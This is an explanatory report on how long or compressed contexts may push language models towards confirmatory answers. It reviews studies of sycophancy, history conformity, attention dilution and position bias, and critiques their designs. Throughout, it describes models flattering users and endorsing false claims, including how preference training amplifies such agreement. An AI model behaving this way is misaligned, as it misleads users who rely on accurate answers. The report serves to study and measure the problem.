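# Context saturation drift and context compression bias in long-context language models

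## What the two terms mean and how each could be measured

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, basing each piece on the text before it. Lawyers, analysts and programmers now give these models very long inputs, such as case files, annual reports, entire code repositories and conversations that run for weeks. Context saturation drift and context compression bias are names for two ways that such long inputs might distort the models' answers.

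Saturation drift occurs when a rising context load, the amount of text a model has received, makes the model more likely to give confirmatory responses. A confirmatory response endorses a claim already present in the question, the conversation, the documents or the model's own earlier output. Compression bias is a systematic difference between the conclusion a model draws from an input that software has shortened and the one it draws from the full input.

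Searches of the web and preprint archives found no study that uses the exact phrase "context saturation drift" or "context compression bias". The relevant findings appear under other names, such as sycophancy, belief drift, context rot and information fidelity. Many of the most direct studies are preprints, which are posted without peer review.

### Tokens, context windows and retrieval

Models read and write text in tokens, which can be single characters, whole words or fragments of long words. For Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. Developers split text in different ways, so the same report can have different token counts in two models.

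The context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the count includes the developer's standing instructions, every earlier message, documents, images, tool definitions and tool results, besides the user's question. The model's answer also counts, as does any reasoning it writes beforehand. In a chat, each answer becomes input for the next turn, so the context grows even when the user types very little.

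The leading developers now offer context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that figure for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and 200,000 for several older Claude models. Gemini 4 has a window of 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input, reasoning and output. OpenAI's documentation page for GPT-6 Astra lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which input can take up at most 922,000. By Google's rule of thumb, a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words.

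That is still too little for a company's archive, and long inputs take a lot of computation to process. Many systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step picks passages from a larger collection and places them in the context for the model to answer from. The search sometimes returns distractors, which are passages that do not contain the answer. Distractors cause trouble mainly when they look relevant.

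### Ways of shortening the input

This report uses "compression" broadly to mean any step that replaces the input with something shorter before the model answers. Truncation is the crudest method. CloudBase's *Context Management*, a cloud platform's documentation, describes an automatic setting that discards the earliest messages until the rest fit. Chat interfaces can work on a similar "first in, first out" basis. Both discard messages based only on their position, so they drop an important correction from the first day of a project as readily as a greeting.

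Extraction keeps selected parts of the original wording and deletes the rest. LLMLingua, a family of extraction tools, uses a small language model to identify which tokens carry information, on the intuition that a token the model can easily predict adds little. According to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), however, good scores on clean test sets do not show whether an agent has lost a constraint from three turns earlier.

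Summarising goes further, because a model writes new text to replace the old. Developers call it compaction when a system automatically summarises earlier turns as a conversation nears the limit of the window. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns, and the developer can choose to keep recent turns word for word. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes a tool from the British government's AI Security Institute in which the evaluator can set the trigger as a token count or a share of the window, with 0.9 as the default. OpenAI returns an encrypted compaction item that people cannot read, so an outside researcher can compare answers before and after compaction but cannot inspect what the item has left out. A related device is the memory profile, a stored summary of a user that is drawn from past conversations and added to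 later ones.

Two summaries of equal length can preserve different evidence. The preprint *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), on financial analysis, compares two prompts. Under the "naive" prompt, a model receives the full source and is told to list the most material facts in a fixed number of bullet points. Under the second, the model, source and number of bullet points stay the same, but the model is told to include the details that make each fact interpretable, such as a comparison, a caveat or an offsetting signal. For instance, both summaries might report rising revenue, while only the second might mention that an acquisition accounts for the rise.

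The remaining methods work inside the model, where each token is a vector, a long list of numbers. Soft compression replaces text with a few learned vectors instead of shorter text. *A Survey on Transformer Context Extension* (2025) contrasts it with "hard" compression and notes that the resulting tokens do not correspond to meaningful words. A person therefore cannot read them to check whether a caveat is missing. One simple version is mean-pooling, which averages groups of vectors. *Simple Context Compression* (2025) develops it for retrieval-augmented generation.

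A model also keeps a KV cache, which stores the keys and values it uses to attend to earlier tokens, or weight them, when computing the next one. The cache grows with the length of the context, and *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) identifies its memory use as the bottleneck for long inputs. Some methods save memory by discarding the entries that score lowest on a measure of importance. The user still sees the whole document, but the model has partly or wholly lost access to some of it.

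### Neighbouring terms

Context rot is the term most easily confused with saturation drift. Anthropic uses it for the decline in accuracy and recall as the token count grows. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report on 18 models, describes performance that becomes less reliable with longer input, even on simple tasks. Evidence of context rot does not by itself show a shift towards confirmation, because accuracy can fall when a model rejects true claims as well as when it accepts false ones.

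"Drift" and "saturated" also have other meanings. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) defines context drift as a gradual departure, over many turns, from behaviour that fits the user's goal, which could involve too much agreement or too little. The preprint *AMEL* (2026), on how earlier verdicts affect later ones, calls a history "saturated" when 90% of the previous verdicts agree, however little of the context window they occupy.

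In compression, *information fidelity* refers to how faithfully a model-written summary can stand in for its source. *Beyond Position Bias* (2026) deals with a different problem from compression bias. In soft compression, a token's position in the input affects how well the method preserves it. This could produce compression bias in documents that always put their caveats at the end, but might produce only noise in documents that scatter them.

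### Four senses of "confirmatory"

Suppose a manager uploads forty supplier contracts and asks a model whether each one allows the supplier to raise prices without notice. The model wrongly answers yes for the thirtieth. This error could have at least four causes.

The manager may have remarked earlier that these suppliers can charge whatever they like, and the model agreed with her. This is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user even when this makes its answer less accurate. To detect it, an experimenter changes the opinion the user expresses and keeps the contract the same.

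The model may also have answered yes because it had answered yes to the previous twenty-nine contracts. This tendency to repeat the pattern of its own earlier answers is called history conformity, and it would have produced a string of noes just as easily if the early contracts had led the model to answer no. An experiment can test for it by varying the earlier verdicts.

A tendency to answer yes is also different, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or on an earlier pattern. A model with this tendency also tends to answer yes to the reverse question, whether the supplier must give notice. If yes is the wrong answer to every question in a study, this tendency cannot be distinguished from sycophancy.

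Finally, the model may have kept to its prior belief, meaning the answer it would give from training alone, without the supplied text. If contracts in this industry usually allow sudden increases, the model may give the usual answer and overlook the unusual clause. An answer from training counts as a confirmatory response only if the context also contains the same claim. But the two often coincide. When one retrieved passage matches the prior belief and another contradicts it, endorsing the matching passage looks like confirmation of the documents. Asking the model the same question without any documents establishes its prior belief.

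These tendencies can conflict. For example, a sycophantic model will often say no to a user who doubts everything. A study that reports only a rise in "agreement" does not establish which of the four tendencies it measured.

### Length, fullness and content

"As the context fills" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the number of tokens or to the share of the window they occupy. A 150,000-token conversation fills 75% of a 200,000-token window but only 15% of a million-token one. If drift depends on the token count, the conversation should have a similar effect in both windows. If it depends on the share filled, drift should be greater in the smaller window. A prompt at GPT-6 Astra's input limit fills only about 88% of the window, because the rest is for output.

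A simple experiment on one model can't separate the effect of the token count from that of the share of the window filled, because the window is fixed and the two rise together. Comparing two models brings in all their other differences. However, Anthropic's interface gives certain Claude models, including Sonnet 5, their window size and the number of tokens remaining. For those models, the share filled is part of the content they receive and could affect the answer separately from the length of the text.

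Content is the more serious confounder. Long conversations contain more statements of the user's opinion and more of the model's own verdicts. Long document sets contain more passages on each side, or many more on one side. When agreement rises with length, any of these could be the cause. Experimenters try to remove them by lengthening the context with filler text instead, but filler can have its own tone or topic, and it moves the evidence further from the question. A careful study uses more than one kind of filler and controls where the evidence appears.

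### Separating poor judgement from a lean towards yes

Even when the content is controlled, a model may give more wrong yes answers for two reasons. It may have become worse at telling true claims from false ones, or more inclined to say yes to any claim. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, provides a measure of each.

The test needs both true and false claims. Let H be the share of true claims that the model accepts and F the share of false claims that it accepts. Then sensitivity, how well the model tells true claims from false ones, is

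d' = z(H) − z(F)

and response bias, a lean towards yes or no that is independent of sensitivity, is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.50 becomes 0, 0.90 becomes about 1.28 and 0.10 becomes about −1.28. A d' of zero means that the model accepts false claims as often as true ones, and higher values mean that it distinguishes them better. A c of zero means that the model has no lean, a negative c means that it leans towards yes, and a positive c means that it leans towards no.

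In the following invented example, half the claims are true. The first row shows a model with a short context, and the other two show alternative outcomes once the context is long.

| Case | H | F | d' | c | Correct answers | Yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short context | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Long context, judgement blurred | 0.69 | 0.31 | about 1.0 | 0 | 69% | 50% |
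| Long context, threshold lowered | 0.98 | 0.31 | about 2.55 | about −0.78 | 83.5% | 64.5% |

False acceptances rise from 10% to 31% in both long-context cases. A study that used only false claims would report the same increase for each and might call it growing agreeableness. But the model with blurred judgement accepts claims as often as before overall, because its rejections of true claims have risen as much as its acceptances of false ones. Only the model with the lowered threshold has become more inclined to accept claims, and it still distinguishes true from false almost as well as before. It is also more accurate than the other model, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would rank its bias towards acceptance as the milder problem.

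The formulas assume that the strength of evidence for true and for false claims follows two normal curves of equal spread. If the spreads differ, d' and c no longer measure sensitivity and bias independently. If H or F is exactly 0 or 1, its z is infinite, so small tests need a correction. Refusals should be counted separately, because counting them as failures to accept lowers both H and F and looks like a lean towards no.

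c measures a lean towards yes, not towards a particular person, so it cannot identify sycophancy by itself. To test for sycophancy, researchers can calculate H and F separately for claims the user has endorsed and claims the user has disputed. If the model accepts both true and false claims more often when the user has endorsed them, it is leaning towards the user.

### What each effect needs as proof

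Measuring saturation drift requires asking the same question at several context lengths while controlling the content. *AMEL* offers a useful design, testing each item alone and then after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns in which the verdicts were 90% yes, 90% no or evenly split. Because every item is tested in every condition, differences between easy and hard items can't be mistaken for an effect of length. The even split matters most for drift, because if c falls with length there too, the model is leaning towards yes without a one-sided history to copy. If answers shift only after one-sided histories, and always towards the majority verdict, the cause is history conformity.

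Still, adding turns also gives the model more verdicts to imitate, and fifty short turns may fill only a small part of a million-token window. A stricter test of saturation would hold the number of earlier verdicts constant and add filler until the context takes up a large share of the window.

Measuring compression bias requires asking the same model the same question with the full input and with the shortened input. The preprint *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. At each of 590 points where the agent's history was compacted into a summary, the researchers restored the same saved state and let the agent continue from either the raw history or the summary. They ran each version three or five times, which is necessary because a model can respond differently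 to identical input. They then compared the agent's next few actions. A test of compression bias in analysis would compare the model's conclusions instead, such as whether a claim is true or an investment is sound.

The definition requires the difference between the paired answers to be systematic. The preprint *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) lists ways in which a shortened text can go wrong, including omission, weakening, reversal of a statement's polarity and errors of scope, such as turning a finding about patients under sixty into one about all patients. Such errors amount to a bias when they mostly push conclusions in one direction, for example when summaries drop caveats more often than headline results. Errors scattered at random over many documents would make conclusions less reliable without consistently shifting them.

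Similarity between the compressed text and the original is poor evidence for or against compression bias. The preprint *When Less is More* (2026) argues that larger compressors can rely more on their priors than on the source, so a fluent reconstruction may contain the wrong details. The comparison therefore has to include the final answers a model gives from each text.

The answer from the full input is only a reference point and may be wrong. If long inputs do cause drift, a good summary could remove some of it, and the paired answers would differ because compression had helped. To deal with this, the design also needs questions with independently known answers and a version of the input shortened to the same length as the compressed one by removing text at random. The random cut shows the effect of shortening regardless of selection, and any remaining difference comes from what the compressor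 kept or how it rewrote it.

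## Theories of why a full context might make a model agree

Several known properties of language models could make them more agreeable as the context fills. Most theories about these properties were developed to explain something else, such as retrieval errors or flattery, so they predict saturation drift only with an extra assumption, which is often the weakest part of the argument.

### Attention spread over more tokens

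Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which each token gathers information from other tokens through attention. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which scores the available tokens for relevance. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

Because the weights have a fixed sum, every added token competes for a share. Suppose that one of n tokens holds the answer and has a score of s, while the other n − 1 tokens all score s − Δ. The weight on the relevant token is

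e^s / [e^s + (n − 1)e^(s − Δ)] = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1).

If Δ is 5, e^Δ is about 148, so the relevant token receives about 13% of the weight in a context of 1,000 tokens and about 0.15% in a context of 100,000, even though its score is the same in both. To keep 13% in the longer context, it would need a Δ of about 9.6, because the required Δ grows with the logarithm of n.

In the preprint *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect score dilution and prove a more general version, in which the rivals need only score close to the target. They also gave Qwen3 models a code repository with one planted bug and a bank's transaction log with one faulty entry. The bug stayed the same while the surrounding code grew from 5 lines to 10,000, and the log grew from 25 operations to 500. Accuracy fell sharply in both tasks, and letting the models reason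 in writing first helped mainly with short inputs. However, the added code was realistic and relevant, so the experiment increased the number of plausible rivals along with the length.

How soon dilution matters depends on how far apart a head's scores are. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that no token's weight can exceed e^δ/n, where δ is the gap between the head's highest and lowest scores. In two Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code, δ averaged 5.7 and 5.8, so a Δ of 5 is realistic for a typical head. But some heads were much sharper, with a gap of up to 14.78 in the smaller model. At that value, the limit stays above 100% until the context reaches about 2.6 million tokens. If training produces a few heads like this, they could still find a relevant passage in a very long context.

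Other changes can also offset dilution. Bansal and colleagues briefly trained each model on the input it was about to answer from, adjusting only the part that forms the attention queries. This raised the scores of a 4-billion-parameter model by an average of 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on parts of two long-context benchmarks. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. If the gap between the attention scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens is large enough, the weight on the relevant tokens stays constant however long the input becomes.

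The formula also simplifies by giving every rival the same score. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) extends the calculation to a mixture of easy distractors, which score far below the target, and hard ones, which score close to it. For example, if 10,000 rival tokens all score 8 below the target, the target receives 23% of the weight. Replacing 100 of them with tokens that score 2 below the target reduces its weight to 5.6%. The same reduction would take about 40,000 additional easy rivals, so dilution depends heavily on what the extra text contains.

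Dilution does not make a model lean towards yes. In the supplier contracts example, a clause that forbids price rises and a clause that permits them both lose weight as the context grows. Sensitivity (d') should therefore fall while response bias (c) stays the same. Dilution might even reduce sycophancy, because a single remark by the user also loses weight.

Dilution can expose an existing lean toward agreement. If a model's c stays at −0.5 and half the claims it sees are true, then at a d' of 4 it accepts 7% of the false claims and answers yes 53% of the time. When d' falls to 1, it accepts 50% of the false claims and answers yes 67% of the time. An experiment that counted only yes answers would show growing agreement, even though the model's lean had not changed.

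### Repetition counted as new evidence

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) proposed that the model behaves as if it were inferring which hidden concept produced the text so far. Each example makes some concepts more probable and others less so. They proved that this can happen when the training data have a particular idealised structure.

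A similar process might apply to claims. In Bayesian inference, a passage changes the odds of a claim by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the passage would be if the claim were true than if it were false. After k independent passages with the same ratio,

final odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^k.

Suppose an analyst asks whether a takeover will go ahead and supplies ten news articles that say it will. The prior probability is 20% (odds of 1:4), and each article has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the articles are independent, the final odds are 0.25 × 1.5^10, or about 14.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 94%. But if all ten copy one agency report, they amount to a single piece of evidence, and the final odds are 0.25 × 1.5, a probability of about 27%. A model that counts the copies as independent will therefore put the probability of the takeover at about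 94% instead of 27%.

A long context can repeat the same claim many times, and a model could mistake the repetition for new evidence. Email threads quote earlier emails, search results repeat the same press release, and the model's own earlier answers restate claims from the documents without adding new evidence.

If this mechanism causes drift, the effect should depend on the number and direction of the statements, not their length. Neutral filler has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the probability. Five articles for the takeover and five equally strong ones against it should cancel out, leaving the probability at 20%. Ten articles against it, each with a ratio of 1/1.5, should reduce the probability to about 0.4%. The shift should also level off as the probability approaches 0% or 100%.

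This argument is incomplete because Bayesian inference doesn't require double counting. The error comes from assuming that the copies are independent, and a reasoner who recognised them as copies would arrive at 27%. A model trained on web text full of duplicates might have learned to discount them.

Models may also not be Bayesian at all. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether a model's predictions stay the same on average after it adds samples of its own output to the data. In the settings they studied, a Bayesian learner's predictions should stay the same, but the models' predictions sometimes changed. This is evidence against the theory that models are exactly Bayesian, although repetition could still sway them in a less orderly way.

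### Training that rewards agreement

Developers often refine a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high predicted rewards. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to favour agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data by Sharma and colleagues that found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of people's preferences.

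Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), work out when training turns this preference into more sycophancy. They start with a prompt that contains a false belief. Let p be the probability that the model endorses the belief before this training. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the average multiplier is m₁ for answers that agree and m₀ for answers that correct the user, the probability of agreement changes by

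p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀].

Agreement therefore rises whenever m₁ is greater than m₀. The size of the rise also depends on how uncertain the model was initially. If m₁ is 1.5 and m₀ is 1, a model that endorsed the false belief 30% of the time will do so about 39% of the time, while a model that started at 2% will only reach about 3%.

To see how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, public reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Agreement received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and selected the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward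 favoured agreement and decreased on the others. This matches the theory, but the match is not very surprising because the researchers used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to select the answers.

On the remaining prompts, correction earned at least as much reward, so preference training need not make a model more sycophantic on every question. Later training can also counteract the effect. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning amplified sycophancy, while larger scale and training for reasoning strengthened resistance to it. Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, cite earlier studies in which sycophancy rose with scale.

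Preference training cannot explain an effect of length by itself, because the formula has no term for the number of tokens. Length could have an effect only by changing the model's initial uncertainty or the reward gap. For example, if dilution makes a model less certain of the facts, p(1 − p) may rise, and the same reward gap would then have a larger effect. In that case, drift should be strongest on difficult questions and weaker in versions of the model without preference training.

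The conversational format might also make models more likely to agree. Kim and Khashabi (2025), as summarised in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that a rebuttal sways models more when it arrives as a follow-up message than when they evaluate it alongside the original answer. A longer conversation leaves room for more such rebuttals, but that effect comes from what the user writes, not from how full the context is.

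### The influence of early text

A passage's position in the context can also affect how much it influences the model's answer. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* gives the example of a lawyer using a model to search a 30-page affidavit. The model is more likely to find the right text if that text is on the first or last pages.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace part of this bias to the causal mask, a rule that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They represent the mask as a graph, with an arrow from each token to every token that can attend to it. Each layer of a transformer applies attention to the output of the previous layer, so information can travel along several arrows in succession. The first token has arrows to all the others and can reach them by the most routes.

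Three tokens are enough to show the effect. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token has drawn a third of its information from each position. In the second layer it again attends equally to all three, but by then half of the second token's information and a third of its own come from the first token. The first token's total share is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61%, compared with 28% for the second and 11% for the third. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain limits on the model's parameters, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers increases, regardless of what the text means.

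Positional encodings, which give the model information about the distance between tokens, can counteract this by favouring nearby text. Wu and colleagues find that adding layers shifts influence towards the start, while a stronger preference for nearby tokens shifts it towards the end.

Their proof concerns a network made only of attention layers. Real transformers also have residual connections, which add the output of attention to each token's existing vector instead of replacing it. The preprint *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows that these connections help recent tokens keep their influence. Tokens at both ends of the context then often have more influence than those in the middle, giving a U-shaped profile. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was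 0.09 for this theory and 0.62 for the attention-only version.

It is less clear how much of the U-shape comes from training. In the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained, retrieval accuracy followed a U-shape when the training data favoured the first and last positions, but not when the answer was equally likely to appear anywhere. *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, a preprint by Chowdhury (2026), reports a U-shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 model both before training, with random parameters, and after it. These results don't directly conflict, because Chowdhury measured how strongly each position can influence the output and does not treat this as a measure of retrieval accuracy. Chowdhury also describes the U-shape as a starting point that better training might overcome.

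The model favours whichever view comes first. If the manager with the supplier contracts begins by saying that suppliers can raise prices at will, or by doubting it, her opening view has an advantage over a contrary clause in the middle. A longer conversation matters indirectly, by changing the contract's position. The contract is the most recent text when she uploads it, but it moves into the middle as the conversation continues, while her opening remark stays at the start. The model could then drift towards her opinion. Swapping the order of the claim and the contrary evidence would show whether position is responsible, and experiments on long documents measure position effects directly.

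### Drift that settles at a stable level

Dongre and colleagues leave the cause of drift open and model how it develops over a conversation. At each turn they give the same history to a test model and to a reference model, GPT-4.1, which also receives the user's original goal. They then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to possible next tokens. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

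D_t = Σ q_t(y) log[q_t(y) / p_t(y)],

where q_t(y) is the test model's probability for token y at turn t and p_t(y) is the reference model's. D_t is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

The model of drift is

D_(t+1) = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t.

Here g is the systematic change from one turn to the next, η_t is bounded random variation, and δ_t is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. g acts as a restoring force if it is positive when divergence is low and negative when divergence is high. Divergence then fluctuates around an equilibrium, which regular reminders should lower.

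In one test, an eight-turn writing task, the models had to produce exactly three bullet points in a formal tone while later instructions increasingly asked for a conversational style. In another test, the models played customers with fixed goals in simulated retail and airline conversations. Divergence fluctuated in both settings without growing steadily.

Reminders at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations reduced average divergence by 6–12%, from 5.83 to 5.39 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and from 6.88 to 6.07 for LLaMA 3.1 70B. Another model rated how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character on a five-point scale, and its ratings rose from about 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. These results suggest that the benefit of a reminder's content can outweigh any harm from the few tokens it adds to the context.

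The evidence for a restoring force is weaker. The researchers fitted a line relating each change in divergence to its current level, and took a negative slope as a sign that divergence was returning to equilibrium. But independent random values around a fixed average also produce a slope of about −1, because a high value is usually followed by a lower one. Five of the six fitted slopes were below −1, whereas the theory's formula for convergence assumes a slope between −1 and 0. The steepest was −2.44, for LLaMA 3.1 8B with reminders. Taken literally, this means each deviation leads to a larger one in the opposite direction, so divergence would never settle.

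The estimated equilibria also changed in opposite directions with reminders, falling from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA 3.1 8B but rising from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. The evidence for the absence of steady growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the proposed explanation, and eight turns are too few to show much about a conversation that fills a million-token window.

KL divergence also cannot distinguish too much agreement from too little, and it might not change at all if both models became more agreeable together. An early plateau in agreement, which some experiments on judging tasks have measured, would not confirm this theory in particular, because agreement would also plateau if the model were counting repeated evidence and approaching certainty.

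### How the predictions differ

| Mechanism | Does agreement grow with length alone? | Does content matter? | Does the effect level off early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention dilution | No, but sensitivity falls and can expose an existing lean | Yes, hard distractors do more damage than easy ones | Only once the relevant text has almost no weight left |
| Repeated evidence | No, neutral filler has no effect | Yes, answers follow the claim with more support | Yes, as the model nears certainty |
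| Preference training | No | Yes, through the user's stated belief and the difficulty of the question | No prediction |
| Position | Only if added text moves evidence into the middle | Yes, through the order of claims and evidence | No prediction |
| Equilibrium | No prediction about agreement, only about divergence | Yes, reminders should reduce divergence | Yes |

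## Experiments that vary the length and content of earlier conversation

Under most of the mechanisms above, text that takes sides should make a model more agreeable, but neutral text of any length should not. In *The Behavioral Ratchet*, a 2026 Zenodo preprint, Prasad tested both length and content in 80,433 trials, with contexts ranging from empty to full.

### Filling the window

Prasad tested six models with context windows of about 32,000 tokens, filling the windows to different degrees with neutral, agreeing or correcting conversation. Prasad then asked each model to confirm false claims and measured the share it confirmed.

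The share rose most for Gemma 3N, a small model from Google, increasing by 10.7 percentage points between an empty context and a full one. At the other extreme, it fell by 1.8 points for DeepSeek V3.1, a far larger model. Prasad concludes that length has less effect on larger models, and that models with roughly 4 to 12 billion parameters get measurably worse while those with 24 billion or more are "flat".

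"Flat" describes DeepSeek V3.1 well enough, but Qwen 72B's share rose from 4.6% to 8.0%. That is only 3.4 points, but it is nearly three-quarters of the starting share. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The main experiment had 67,708 trials, or about 11,000 per model, and even with only 1,000 independent trials at each end, a rise of this size would be about three standard errors from zero. The true margin is probably smaller, because trials that reuse the same claims are not fully independent. The six models come from several developers and differ in much besides size, so the study can't show that size is what protects the larger ones.

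In both Gemma 3N and Qwen 72B, changing the type of filler made a larger difference than going from an empty context to a full one. Gemma 3N confirmed 41.2% of the false claims after one type and 25.1% after another, while Qwen 72B confirmed 10.2% and 4.2% respectively. The theory of repeated evidence roughly predicts this result, which is hard to explain if fullness alone drives agreement.

Prasad calls the outcome sycophancy, but every claim was false, so a rise could equally reflect poorer judgement. The filler also repeats a small set of templates, whereas real conversations are more varied, and a model may be unusually likely to imitate or ignore repeated text. A single judge model scored the answers. Mistakes that were equally common at every length would mostly obscure differences between conditions, but the judge's mistakes could create a trend if full contexts led to longer or more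 hedged answers that it tended to misscore.

Three follow-ups make up the rest of the trials: 4,140 with corrections injected into the conversation, 4,799 with mixed filler and 3,786 at a finer grain. The corrections most directly test the "ratchet" in the title, which implies a change that goes only one way. If an injected correction brought the share of confirmed claims back down, the change would not be a ratchet. Mixed filler is closer to an ordinary conversation, in which a model agrees with some things and disputes others. Each follow-up is only 6–7% of the size of the main experiment, so it can detect only fairly large differences.

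All six models had the same window size, so the study can't separate the effect of the number of tokens from the effect of how full the window is. Text that fills one of these windows would fill only about 3% of a million-token window.

### Earlier verdicts and later ones

In *AMEL*, Temkit Sid-Ali used much shorter histories made up entirely of judgements. The June 2026 revision of the preprint covers 84,088 calls to 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and several small models that run on a single computer. The models answered yes or no to one of three questions, which were whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each question had 21 test items, split equally into clearly good, clearly bad and borderline. Each model judged each item ten times with no history and ten times after each kind of history.

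The design tests for history conformity rather than sycophancy, because the user supplies items but no opinions, and the verdicts in the history appear as the model's own.

The main effect size is d = −0.17, which is small by the usual conventions. Here d is the average shift in a model's answers divided by the standard deviation of those shifts. In 1,280 of 8,387 comparisons (15.3%), the model's most common answer after a history differed from its most common answer to the same item alone. For code, the figure was 29.3%. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since the models' answers varied slightly between repetitions even without a history.

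Longer histories did not produce larger shifts. The correlation between the number of earlier turns and the size and direction of the shift was −0.001, and five turns had about the same effect as fifty. Temkit also placed five one-sided verdicts at the start of a fifty-turn history, at the end, or spread throughout, with the other 45 turns evenly split. Their position made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the theory that early text has a special influence, although the test covered only two small models and one of the three questions.

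Temkit tested no histories of one to four turns, so the shift could have reached its plateau after a single verdict. One of the small models, Llama 3.2 3B, also departed from the plateau on one measure, the probability it gave to "yes" as the first word of its answer. Between five and fifty turns, that probability rose by 0.04 after mostly-no histories and by 0.13 after mostly-yes ones. GPT-4.1 Nano showed little or no such growth.

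Items on which a model gave inconsistent answers when judging them alone shifted more (d = −0.36) than items on which it always gave the same answer (d = −0.15). Mostly-no histories had stronger effects than mostly-yes ones. When Temkit paired the comparisons by item, the average absolute shift was 0.169 after mostly-no histories and 0.111 after mostly-yes histories, a ratio of 1.52.

The same preprint reports a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty about an item and the size of the shift, but part of this correlation comes from chance variation. If a model answers yes to an item half the time, the proportion of yes answers in two sets of ten will differ by about 0.18 on average by chance alone, while an item that always gets the same answer will show no difference. This affects the d values less, because chance shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

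### Which way the verdicts moved

It is less clear that the models conformed. *AMEL* defines the bias score as

P(target answer | history) − P(target answer | no history),

where the target is "no" after mostly-no and evenly split histories and "yes" after mostly-yes ones. A positive score should therefore mean that the model moved towards the majority verdict. Yet the headline score is negative, and the abstract describes it as a shift towards the history. The caption to the chart of individual models likewise labels negative scores as conforming. The two readings give very different results:

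| Earlier verdicts | Average score | By the definition | By the preprint's main account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% no | −0.113 | Yes answers rise by 11.3 points | Models say no more often |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | Yes answers rise by 10.1 points | Models say no more often |
| 90% yes | +0.053 | Yes answers rise by 5.3 points | Models say yes more often |

Several details in *AMEL* favour the definition. An appendix lists five rude or angry comments that GPT-4.1 Nano called inappropriate in all ten trials without a history. After ten mostly-no turns, the model called all five appropriate in all ten trials, and each has a score of −1. In measurements of first-word probability, both one-sided histories made "yes" more likely in both models tested.

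At least in the experiment that moved the five one-sided verdicts around, a negative score after a mostly-no history almost certainly means more yes answers. The average scores there were between −0.36 and −0.39. Without a history, those two models gave "yes" a probability of only 0.13 and 0.14 on the same code items, which is too low to fall by 0.36. The probability of "no" started at about 0.86, so it could fall that far.

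If the same is true of the other models, any kind of history made models more inclined to say yes, and a mostly-no history did so most. The headline finding would then not be conformity to the history. One possible reason for the shift is contrast. The earlier verdicts in *AMEL* were correct, so a mostly-no history consisted mainly of terrible code, abusive comments or unhealthy meals, and a borderline item may look good after them. However, the evidence for a general shift toward yes comes mainly from two small models, and others may have behaved differently. Temkit has released the individual responses, so counting the yes answers in each condition would settle the question. The findings about the size of the shifts, including the lack of growth after five turns, do not depend on the answer.

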